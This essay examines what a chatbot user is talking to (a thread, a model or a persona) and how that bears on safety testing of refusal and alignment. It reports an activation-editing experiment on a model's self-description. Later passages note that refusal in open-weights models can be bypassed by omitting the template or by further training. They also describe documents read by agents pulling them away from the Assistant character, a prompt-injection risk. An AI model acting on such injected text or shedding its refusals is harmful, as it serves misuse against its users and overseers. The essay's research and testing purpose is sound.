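In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that chatbot users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behavior makes sense when we interpret it as having that belief. This doesn't require a mind, so a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can quasi-believe that the apartment has a certain shape.

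Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a thread, a series of processing steps linked by the conversation's history. He rules out the model because it is an abstract set of numbers whose behavior varies too much between contexts. He also rules out any particular computer, since a service can send successive messages in a conversation to different machines. A thread can continue even if the service switches to another model partway through.

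If he is right, "Is this model aligned?" and "Is the thing I'm talking to aligned?" are different questions. The same network can support one thread that refuses a request and another that complies with it. The template would help determine how a thread behaves, along with the weights and the conversation so far.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a single prompt telling the model to act as a villain can reverse these quasi-beliefs. Telling it to behave as a Python interpreter interrupts the apparent personality altogether, though the thread continues. The continuity of a thread therefore guarantees very little about values.

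Beckmann and Butlin think that personas may better mark the boundaries between minds. On one view they defend as plausible, a conversation can contain two minds in succession if the model's character changes completely. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all such candidates for a mind and calls the continuing conversational partner an illusion. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary, including around the instance, the model or the persona. Safety testers have to specify which of these they are testing, even if we haven't decided which is a mind.

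An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows that a character can depend on the conversation's history. As a model reads and writes, it stores information about each token for later use. The researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They then edited the stored information for the model's earlier replies, moving it about 15% along the Assistant Axis in some layers, and asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it.

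The weights, the template and the words of the conversation were the same in both cases, so the character depends partly on information carried forward from earlier replies. Testing the weights in a fresh conversation or comparing templates would not reveal this. The result is preliminary and comes from one model and one conversation.

### When the answer matters

If a company always applies the template, refusal that depends entirely on it could be almost as useful as a global trait, because customers may never see how the model behaves without it. The company would still have to check for conversations in which the model stops acting as the Assistant despite the template, as happened when Claude received only a placeholder. It would also have to repeat its safety tests after changing the format, especially if the shortcut view is right, because a better layout for tools could also alter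 the signals the model relies on to refuse.

Someone who wants harmful answers from an open-weights model can leave out the template or weaken refusal by training the model further. If alignment were a global trait, present with or without the template, misuse would be harder but still possible. A global trait would help more with accidents, such as software dropping part of the template or a developer using the wrong one. Tests run without the template would also be better evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

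Agents are the hardest case because they stay inside a template but mostly process text that isn't conversation. If a person types 200 words of instructions and the agent then reads 40 documents of 1,000 words each, the person's message is about 0.5% of what the agent has read. Any of those documents might contain instructions, stories or other speakers.

On the shortcut view, an agent might be fairly safe if its template adds a new assistant header after every document, because each header would give the model another chance to refuse. On the character view, the documents themselves may be more of a concern, because they could draw the model away from the Assistant character even with every marker in place. The agent's earlier actions could also matter if the model rebuilds its character partly from them. On the network view, neither the headers nor the documents should make much difference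 to safety.

A developer could test these predictions by placing the same harmful instruction after a short conversation and after a long series of documents, each with and without extra headers. If the headers restored refusals, better formatting might be enough. If they didn't, and the model's activations had moved away from the Assistant, the developer would need to make the character more stable.
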